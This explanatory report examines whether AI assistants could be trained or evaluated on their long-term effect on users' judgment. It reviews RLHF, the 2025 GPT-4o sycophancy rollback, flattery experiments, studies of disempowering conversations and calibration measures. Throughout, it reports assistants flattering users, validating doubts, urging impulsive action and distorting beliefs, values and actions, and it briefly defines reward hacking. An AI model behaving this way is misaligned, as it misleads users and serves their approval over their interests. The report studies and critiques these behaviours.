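# Using Long-Term Effects on Users' Reasoning to Train or Evaluate AI Assistants

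## Per-turn approval and the proposal to replace it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, which are programs that write text piece by piece. Their developers train them to hold useful conversations. The first stage, pre-training, uses a vast amount of text to produce a model that can continue almost any document. The later stages, called post-training, give the model its habits as an assistant, such as how long its answers run, when it refuses, and whether it tells a user that a plan is bad. Part of post-training relies on per-turn approval, in which a person reads a single reply, or two side by side, and immediately judges whether it is good or which is better.

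A rating given right after a response can't capture how the response affects the user later. Someone who consults an assistant every day for six months may become better or worse at weighing evidence, or stay the same, and their ratings of individual responses don't show which. The proposal is therefore to train assistants, or at least evaluate them, by their long-term effect on users' judgment quality, meaning how well people form beliefs, weigh evidence, set their confidence and decide when to rely on others. The long-term effect is the difference between users' judgment quality weeks or months later and what it would have been if the same people had used another assistant or none.

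### How approval becomes a reward

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn verdicts into behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of good answers so that it can follow instructions. People then compare replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

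The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, ties that number to human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

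Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P over all the recorded pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score has no absolute meaning, and adding ten to every reply's score would not change any prediction. A high score means only that raters would probably pick that reply over the alternatives. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen reply in the data is often not correct, only better than the one it was compared with.

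Developers then train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, since a reward model is unreliable at scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

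This set-up omits what matters most for long-term effects, which is how a reply changes the user. Researchers built reinforcement learning for problems in which an action changes the situation the learner faces next, as a chess move changes the board, and the learner maximises its total reward over the whole game. RLHF, as Lambert explains, is a single-step problem. The model replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the last reply, so the mathematics does not represent a user who returns a week later, better informed or more confused. A developer could score whole conversations instead of replies and still have no term for how the user is affected afterwards.

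Many of the verdicts come from paid labellers, whom developers hire through data companies. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches and puts the price of a small one at about $500,000. Other verdicts come from the public. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are common across the industry. Depending on the product, companies may use those clicks to train the next model or only to compare models. After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes thumbs data as one of the rewards in that update's training and one of the measures in the small user trials the company runs before a launch.

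Users can also signal approval without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of chat logs for implicit feedback, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of that feedback improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones, so this kind of approval is a noisy signal even for the narrow task of improving the next reply.

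### What else shapes an assistant

Current assistants are trained on more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI lists several rewards that it weighs against each other in training: whether answers are correct, helpful, and safe, whether they fit the company's written specification, and whether users like them. The company chooses how much weight to give user approval.

Written specifications now play a large part in how assistants are trained and evaluated. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target for training and evaluation, usually set up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, and adds that no single method teaches all of it. The specification states the company's intention to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's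 Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants from its models and says that the document plays a crucial role in training them. Human choices are still used too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two 2026 configurations of one model, names the constitution's values as the aim of post-training but also mentions crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection".

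AI feedback replaces some of the human raters with a model that makes the comparisons. According to Lambert, outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer against a known solution or run the code, which is better than relying on anyone's opinion. Developers call training with these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics split the quality of a reply into explicit criteria; an AI judge scores each one, and a formula combines the scores into a single reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says rubrics are strong in tasks that call for partial credit, good explanation, safety or pedagogy, but prefers checkable rewards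 wherever they exist because they are cheaper and less subjective.

Advice on whether to leave a job can't be checked against a correct answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in open-ended domains generally, along with expensive human annotation and learned reward models that are prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. The paper proposes training with a set of rubric criteria that changes as training goes on. As evidence that this works for creative writing, it reports that people preferred the trained model's output to the base model's in 70.5% of comparisons. That is a sensible test of creative writing, but it still uses per-turn approval to evaluate the final model, even though the training needed no fresh human ratings.

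So approval is a smaller part of training than the textbook account of RLHF suggests, but the other signals are also short-term. A rubric scores a reply, and a code checker scores a finished task. A specification can require behaviour that serves people in the long run, but the judge who applies it still reads only the reply and can't observe the person who received it.

### The proposal

The worry is older than the current training methods. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that assistants that know only users' revealed preferences (what people choose, rather than what they would want on reflection) may serve short-term goals while harming long-term well-being. It identifies commercial incentives as the most likely cause, and leaves how to balance short-term goals with long-term well-being as an open research question.

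In *Position*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on companies that provide language models to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being instead of next-turn approval. They consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and looking things up. Their concern is with relationships, moral questions, hard decisions and self-improvement, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves the user best.

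Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A reward model that scores one exchange at a time rates the comforting answer higher, and giving that answer once may be fine. But weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single-turn evaluation penalises that delay.

Anderson and colleagues propose a mode in which users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it would briefly give reasons tied to the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it, which is also the core of the paper's answer to the charge of paternalism. The company would also measure success differently, by contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation to ask how things had gone. It would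 use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only where they had proved valid.

The paper proposes three kinds of training signal, which take increasing effort to obtain. The first is features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how the whole will turn out, so the assistant can be rewarded without the wait. The third compares entire histories and favors those that ended in less regret or greater clarity, which requires someone to collect the outcomes over time.

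Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that adding a new mode to the product, on top of the same model, would be enough. They answer that a model optimised for short-term approval will keep undermining whatever a designer builds around it. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment to show it, and they report neither a trained model nor a validated follow-up question. The paper is an argument and a design sketch, and much of it depends on the qualifier "where validated".

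Well-being is also a broader target than reasoning. The paper defines it as support for a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, which include more accurate beliefs as well as reduced regret, progress toward goals, self-regulation and better relationships. The established instruments it recommends for studies are the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which are questionnaires on flourishing and life satisfaction, not tests of judgment. Well-being and reasoning don't always improve together. A user who learns to read the evidence on a failing business correctly may be less satisfied with life for some time, while another may feel splendid despite handing every decision to the assistant. An assistant trained on well-being could therefore do everything that Anderson and colleagues ask without improving its users' reasoning. Targeting judgment quality instead would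 leave out some of what they care about but give researchers something more definite to measure.

### Three uses of a long-term measure

Suppose that someone had a measure of this kind. What it would have to withstand depends on what they did with it.

The least demanding use of long-term effects is to produce a research finding. Researchers give two groups assistants that behave differently, wait some months, and compare the groups' averages. They can work slowly, spend a lot on each participant, and run the study only once.

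A test used to decide on a release (an evaluation signal, in this report's terms) has to produce results before the release. OpenAI put out five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, the company would replace a model before a three-month follow-up was finished. The differences to be detected are also smaller, because a release test compares a candidate with the version now in use, which may be nearly the same model. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

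A measure used as a training reward must also score individual replies or conversations, in large numbers, because an average difference between two groups doesn't show which replies to reinforce. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the assistant may learn to raise it without changing the user's judgment.

### The argument in seven premises

Written out in full, the case for training assistants on users' long-term judgment has seven premises.

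1. **Per-turn approval misses long-term effects.** The replies that people prefer at the time differ, often enough to matter, from the replies that leave them better at judging for themselves. If the two coincided, approval would already do the job at a fraction of the price.
2. **Researchers can measure judgment quality.** The measure has to register how well people think, separately from how they feel and from how good the assistant is. That makes unaided performance, how well someone does when the assistant is not available, an obvious thing to look at.
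3. **Different model behaviours change it differently.** It is not enough that using an assistant changes people. If every assistant changed them to the same degree, a developer would have nothing to select for.
4. **Early surrogates can predict it.** A surrogate is something that researchers can measure now in place of an outcome that arrives late.
5. **Training can carry a late outcome back to single replies.** This is the problem of credit assignment: working out which of many earlier replies caused what happened in the end, in a life where a great deal else was going on.
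6. **The measure survives optimisation.** Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people optimise it. The premise is that this one would hold up well enough.
7. **Companies can collect it lawfully and affordably.** Follow-ups touch on private matters, many users will ignore them, and somebody has to pay.

The training reward requires all seven premises to hold. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is about 20%. A good measure of judgment would make a good surrogate easier to find and harder to game, so the premises are not really independent and the true chance could well be higher. The weaker uses require fewer premises. A research finding needs only the second and third, plus enough volunteers. A test before release also needs the seventh, and the fourth unless the company is willing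 to delay a model for months. Neither use depends on credit assignment.

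## Evidence that approval and later benefit come apart

The ideal way to test the first premise, that per-turn approval misses long-term effects, would be to record how thousands of people rate an assistant's replies and then assess the same people's judgment months later. The evidence so far is less direct and comes from a product update that went wrong, experiments on personal advice, users' ratings of real conversations, and a military academy that randomly assigned students to professors.

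### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please and agree too much "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the new version because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong call.

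The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also been used in training. A model that had learned to earn approval would probably get high approval in the trial whether or not it had become worse.

It is less clear how much the clicks contributed. The update introduced the reward based on them alongside fresher data and changes to the handling of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, but it reported no comparison with the same model trained without the clicks. It also did not measure whether anyone reasoned worse after a few days with the flattering version. The episode is good evidence that approval can favour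 behaviour that the developer itself considers harmful once it looks closely, but the harm to users' judgment remains an inference.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Some people who have been misled never become dissatisfied, and that change would not help in their case.

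### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can vary the flattery while holding everything else fixed, which OpenAI's account could not do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Each participant took the place of someone the voters had ruled against, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's conduct or sided with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a live model, which the researchers had set up either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial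 systems did.

Participants who received the flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the source more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the AI with similar questions. A company that used any of those ratings to choose between the two models would pick the one that made people surer of themselves and less inclined to make amends.

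In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI lower for quality and trust, but the flattery shifted their judgments just as much. Low ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that advice had no influence.

The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. This likely helps explain the effect, since participants got more encouragement and had less to consider.

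The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which most resemble ordinary use. In those conversations the model also had only the participant's account of the conflict, and some participants who came to feel more in the right may have been right. Participants answered all the outcome questions immediately after the exchange. A stated intention to apologise may not lead to an apology, and it is even weaker evidence that the person will judge the next conflict better.

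The most serious difficulty is that the study compared flattery with disapproval, so the difference between the groups mixes the effect of endorsement with the effect of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, built a neutral assistant for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by using a second model call to remove validating language from each reply. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering assistant did not lead participants to blame the other party more, or to take that party's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, namely whether participants felt they were in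 the right and wanted to make amends, so both results can be true. Still, a fair part of the effect they found may have come from the benefits of criticism rather than the harm of flattery.

The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas. In session after session, people with the flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful than the others did and felt better afterwards. At the end, they scored almost the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the researchers had listed that outcome as exploratory.

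Over three weeks, flattery had no measurable effect, good or bad, on the outcome closest to judgment. Selecting assistants by session ratings would still have favored the flattering one. This supports a modest version of the premise, in which approval is a poor guide to later benefit but not a sign of later harm.

A separate dispute concerns how common flattery is. Cheng and colleagues also tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned the human baselines, which included highly rated online comments. The published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, acknowledges that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use an assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. The choice of baseline affects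 the 49% figure but not the experiments.

### Ratings of real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the assistant and the topics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how people use an assistant on their own, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, so this is a company's data about its own product.

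They searched for conversations that could leave a person with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions at odds with their values. In reality distortion, the assistant might confirm that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them. In value judgment distortion, it might call a partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave. In action distortion, it might write a message to the partner that the user sends unchanged. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

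According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe cases occurred in 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,000 conversations, depending on the kind, and mild cases in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with about 5% of those on health and wellness and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

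These grades describe what the researchers call disempowerment potential. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did next, so the classifier can only flag the types of conversation that might do harm. It may also flag a conversation in which someone hands a decision to the assistant and gets excellent advice.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. In the smaller set of conversations where the text suggested that the user had adopted the belief or acted on the advice, ratings were above average for some kinds of distortion and below average for others.

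| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, share of all conversations | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it had become real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | about 1 in 1,300 | above average | above average |
| Value judgment | about 1 in 2,100 | above average | well below average |
| Action | about 1 in 6,000 | above average | well below average |

The above-average ratings are suggestive, but they don't show that users prefer a distorting reply to a better one, because no user saw two replies to the same message. Rating is also optional, and users probably do it more often when a conversation was unusually good or bad.

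Timing could also account for part of the gap. The overall share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same period, most sharply after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, so some gap in ratings between flagged and other conversations would appear in the pooled figures even if users were indifferent to distortion. The same pattern appeared in every topic, which controls for the mix of topics but not for timing. Comparing conversations within each month would control for timing.

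### Regret and false belief

The split in the last column is largely due to how the signs become visible. A user who has sent a message drafted by Claude and seen it go badly may come back and say so. The researchers' summaries include phrases such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The classifier used remarks like these, among other evidence, to identify actualised action distortion, and a person who writes them is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Both the label and the low ratings therefore result from the user noticing that something went wrong.

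False beliefs give no such signal. The signs that a user had adopted one were statements like "you've opened my eyes", or steps the user took because of the belief, such as ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement. Most of these users kept believing. From their perspective, the assistant had helped them see the truth, so a high rating made sense.

This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix approval ratings simply by collecting them later. A follow-up after a month would catch the regretted message, but it would miss the conspiracy theory, or count it as a success, for as long as the user still believed it. Ratings given in hindsight, which a later section discusses as a training method, have the same limitation because they correct only the errors that a reply's consequences expose. So does long-term satisfaction, the target that OpenAI named after its rollback.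 A test of judgment could avoid this limitation by checking whether the evidence supported the belief, regardless of how the user felt about it.

The true rates of adopted false beliefs and regretted actions are unknown, because the researchers saw one conversation at a time and couldn't detect regret that a user never mentioned to Claude. In the unrated sample, they found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They treat these figures as lower bounds.

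### What a preference model selects

Sharma and colleagues tested whether reward models learn users' preference for being validated and told what to do, and their results did not support the claim in that form. If a reward model did learn this preference, training with it would be expected to make the assistant more validating and more directive.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending at a point where a careless reply could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a small model instructed to validate and direct the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which ones supported the distortion.

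The test itself is called best-of-N sampling. The researchers draw N replies and keep the one that a preference model, another name for a reward model, scores highest. A larger N means stronger selection, so the method imitates training without changing the assistant. Suppose that a share p of the replies to some prompt are disempowering. The share among the selected replies depends on what the preference model favours:

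- If it is indifferent, the share stays at p however large N is.
- If it always avoids disempowering replies, one gets through only when all N are of that type, so the share falls to pᴺ.
- If it always seeks them out, the share rises to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is 50% and N is 4, these are 50%, about 6% and about 94%. The researchers used the two extremes as reference points and also tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting replies with this model did not lower the share that were disempowering, or raise it substantially.

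Flattery stayed about flat here, although the simple story predicts a rise. This suggests that a curated preference model differs from raw clicks, presumably because its training data contain more than users' immediate reactions. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since its problem arose when a reward based directly on clicks diluted a main signal that had been limiting flattery. On this evidence, the case against raw user approval is stronger than the case against preference training in general. But this preference model would not do much to reduce flattery either, so any improvement would have to come from another part of training.

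The flat line may not mean that the preference model scores directive replies the same as others. The model could favour them on some prompts and disfavour them on others, which would average out to no effect. The researchers also found that the grader had labelled some replies differently for no apparent reason, and such random labelling would hide a real preference in either direction.

The examples are also mild. In one, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat, take ten minutes and then do 45 minutes of work. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The grader marked the first reply as disempowering. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, so the Bradley-Terry formula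 predicts that 73% of raters would prefer the first. This user seems very unlikely to have been better off with the second reply, that day or six months later. When the label reflects tone more than consequences, a preference for the "disempowering" reply is not evidence that approval and benefit diverge.

### Professors and follow-on courses

The evidence so far lacks a later outcome that somebody else measures, but education research has one. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy's registrar randomly assigned students to sections of the compulsory courses, so the better students could not seek out the better professors. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and sat the same exams, and each professor marked one question for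 the whole year group. Students then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses that built on calculus.

This allowed the two economists to estimate how much each calculus professor raised students' marks in calculus and how much the professor raised the same students' marks in the later courses. They ranked the professors on both and compared the rankings with the students' evaluations. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and −1 would mean they were exactly reversed.

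Students' evaluations of professors correlated at 0.36 with the professors' effect on calculus marks and at −0.31 with their effect on later marks. Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who helped them on the current exam and lower ratings to those whose teaching improved their later marks. The professor who ranked last for students' later performance ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus marks.

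These results call for some caution, partly because the effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation, or a little over half a percentage point. The negative relation with later marks was statistically significant for only three of the six evaluation questions reported, and borderline for the other three. Carrell and West's 2008 working paper, which covered more subjects, reported that evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than a negative relation. They could only speculate about what caused the negative relation. Professors saw the exam in advance, and some may have focused their teaching on what it would cover.

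The study is a closer parallel to AI assistants than it looks. The students' evaluations correspond to user approval, and their later marks measure a form of unaided performance, since the calculus professor is no longer there to help. We can't tell from the study whether the pattern carries over from a semester with a human teacher to six months with a chatbot, or from calculus to judgment in general.

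### Where users can check the result

Students' evaluations at the academy tracked how well the professor had prepared them for the exam they were facing. People seem to rate reasonably well what they can observe at the time, which is the best argument for using approval. Someone who asks for a script to rename a thousand files, for example, can run it and see the result within seconds, so their thumbs-up or thumbs-down is informative. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found a low rate of distortion in software conversations, which is consistent with people rating observable results well.

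This evidence is consistent with a gap between approval and later benefit but doesn't establish one, because neither company compared thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with whether the code kept working. Users may also be right to approve of a script and still learn nothing from receiving it. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left most loss of skill out of their definition of disempowerment, counting it only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their figure for software therefore doesn't show whether programmers who rely on Claude can still find a bug without it.

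The evidence for a gap between approval and later benefit is strongest for personal advice, especially about conflicts with other people. Experiments there varied the reply and measured both users' ratings and changes in how they judged their own conduct, but the longest follow-up lasted three weeks and found no loss of intellectual humility. For false beliefs, ratings of real conversations also suggest a gap, but this evidence doesn't compare different replies. For learning, studies using random assignment have found the gap with human professors, and extending it to AI tutors is an assumption. The gap is also assumed for medical, legal and financial questions, where users have the least basis for approval because they often can't check an answer for months. In coding and other work that users can test immediately, approval is probably a decent guide to the quality of the result, but how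 it relates to users' own later ability is unknown.

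## What good judgment is and how it can be measured

The flattery experiments measured how sure of themselves people felt and how humble they were, and the Air Force study used exam marks. These all bear on judgment, but none measures it directly. A developer who wants to improve users' judgment first has to turn the broad definition into testable standards.

Good judgment means forming beliefs that fit the evidence, giving stronger evidence more weight, matching confidence to the reasons for it, and deferring to another person or a machine when, and only when, they are the better guide. These standards apply to how people reach a belief, so a person with good judgment can still be wrong. A doctor who believes a lump is harmless, and is rightly 90% confident, will be wrong in about one such case in ten.

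### Neighbouring qualities

Someone who asks an assistant about mortgages for six months will learn a lot about mortgages, and that knowledge will help them choose one. Judgment helps when the known facts don't settle a question or two sources disagree. Knowledge and judgment are hard to separate completely, because knowing a subject makes it easier to spot a weak argument about it. Test designers get around this by giving everyone the same documents to reason from, or by scoring whether people know how much they know.

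Well-being is a poor substitute for a measure of judgment because it can fall while judgment improves. Agreement with the assistant is also a poor substitute, because agreement also rises when users adopt the assistant's errors. It is more tempting than well-being because a company could compute it from its own logs, and if the assistant is usually right, users who move towards its opinions will usually become more accurate.

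Productivity with an assistant depends on both the user and the assistant, so it is not a measure of the user's judgment alone. A programmer who closes twice as many bug reports with an assistant may understand the code better than before, or may have stopped reading it. Particular skills, such as long division or parallel parking, are also different from judgment, though the line between the two is not always obvious.

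### Hard cases

Unaided performance is a poor measure of judgment on tasks that people can safely leave to a machine for good. Someone who has driven by GPS for ten years may be unable to cross town without it, and a test of navigation without GPS would record a large loss. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill need not be disempowering. The driver's judgment is intact as long as they notice when the GPS sends them the wrong way. Losing some other skills does damage judgment. For example, a person who can no longer do rough arithmetic won't see that an invoice is ten times too high.

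A pharmacist who lets a drug-interaction database overrule her memory shows good judgment if the database is more accurate than she is and she has good reason to think so. Deference is a fault when it doesn't depend on how reliable the source is. A tester can only find out whether her deference depends on reliability by watching her use a source that is sometimes wrong.

A third user spends months talking through evidence with an assistant, learns to weigh it more carefully, and concludes that the company behind the assistant needs much stricter regulation. This user's judgment has improved, even if the company dislikes the conclusion. Testers can therefore score people's conclusions only on questions that events settle. On questions that remain disputed, they have to score how people handled the evidence, not whether they reached an approved conclusion. Someone still has to decide what counts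 as handling evidence well, and a later section discusses who that should be.

Good judgment is hardest to measure on questions of values. If a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her ailing father, nothing that happens later will prove her right or wrong. A tester could check the facts she relies on, such as the cost of care, and whether she would choose the same way if someone described the options differently. But consistency is a minimal requirement, which even a fanatic can meet. Sharma and colleagues test whether the judgment is really her own. That seems the right question, but outsiders can't check the answer.

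The measures below leave out most of this case. This is a serious gap because the evidence that approval is misleading is strongest for personal advice, where many questions are partly about values.

### Repeating a test

Psychologists check a test by giving it to the same people twice. If nothing has changed in between, people should keep roughly the same positions relative to one another. The correlation between the two sets of scores, called retest reliability, is 1 if those positions stay exactly the same and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second.

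Suppose the test's reliability is 0.65 and the standard deviation of scores between people is 1. One person's score will then change by chance between two sittings with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.65)), or about 0.84, so a user could easily gain half a point by luck. Averages over many users vary much less. With 1,000 users on each of two assistants, the chance difference between the groups' average changes has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a study would detect a true difference of 0.1 about three times in four. Such a test is good enough to compare two assistants, but it is close to useless for rewarding an assistant for its effect on one user.

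Very high reliability also has a drawback. If people's scores stay the same for decades, the test may be measuring something that no assistant will change.

People also do better on questions they have seen before, which psychologists call a practice effect. This is a serious problem for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite studies in which 40 to 50% or more of online and student participants had already seen the puzzles. In their own sample, 83% of people got at least two of the four right. A comparison group accounts for the average gain from practice, because users of both assistants take the test twice. It doesn't correct for the difference that arises if users of one assistant have been asking it about the puzzles.

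That would be a form of coaching, which raises the score without improving judgment. Every measure is vulnerable to coaching in some way.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. A good forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

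The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that the forecaster gives to "yes", and let o be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The score adds up the squared errors on the two possible answers, which are equal:

Brier score = (f − o)² + ((1 − f) − (1 − o))² = 2(f − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong answer scores 2, and "50%" always scores 0.5.

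Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. If someone thinks an event has probability p and announces f, they should expect a score of 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²], where lower is better. This is smallest when f equals p, so overstating or understating their confidence makes the expected score worse. A person who believes 60% and says 60% expects 0.48. Saying 80% raises that to 0.56, and saying 90% raises it to 0.66.

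The main drawback is the time it takes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe a large forecasting tournament in which thousands of people answered more than 100 questions over about nine months, and the organisers picked the top 2% as "superforecasters". With fewer questions, luck affects the scores too much. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) compares 326 volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 questions to be settled with their accuracy on the next 94, and reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. The volunteers chose which questions to answer and on average answered only about 14, so luck is probably much of the reason the correlations weren't higher.

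Researchers have looked for quicker tests of forecasting skill. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), people's average score on cognitive tests correlated at −0.7 with their forecasting scores, where a lower forecasting score is better. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in people's forecasting accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

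The one-hour test includes some real forecasting questions, and testers have to wait a month or more for the answers, as a participant in the original tournament notes in *the forecasting proficiency test* on the blog Telling the Future. The blog puts the share explained by the cognitive tasks alone at about 40%. Both kinds of test are better at identifying weak forecasters than at separating good ones from the best. This limitation matters less for an assistant with millions of ordinary users than for a tournament meant to find the best forecasters.

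Quizzes avoid the wait by asking people true-or-false questions and how sure they are of each answer. Researchers then subtract the percentage of correct answers from the average confidence. A score of zero means people were neither overconfident nor underconfident. It is much easier to coach people to do well on this measure than on the Brier score. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer and always reports 50% confidence will appear almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything. The same strategy gets a Brier score of 0.5.

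### With and without the assistant

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts in January, before she has an assistant. Each time, she picks the answer she thinks is more likely and gives it a probability of 80%, and 60 of her answers are right. After six months with an assistant, she makes another 100 forecasts with its help and 100 without it, on questions of similar difficulty.

| Sitting | Her stated confidence | Correct answers | Average Brier score |
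|---|---|---|---|
| January, alone | 80% | 60 of 100 | 0.56 |
| July, with the assistant | 80% | 80 of 100 | 0.32 |
| July, alone | 80% | 60 of 100 | 0.56 |

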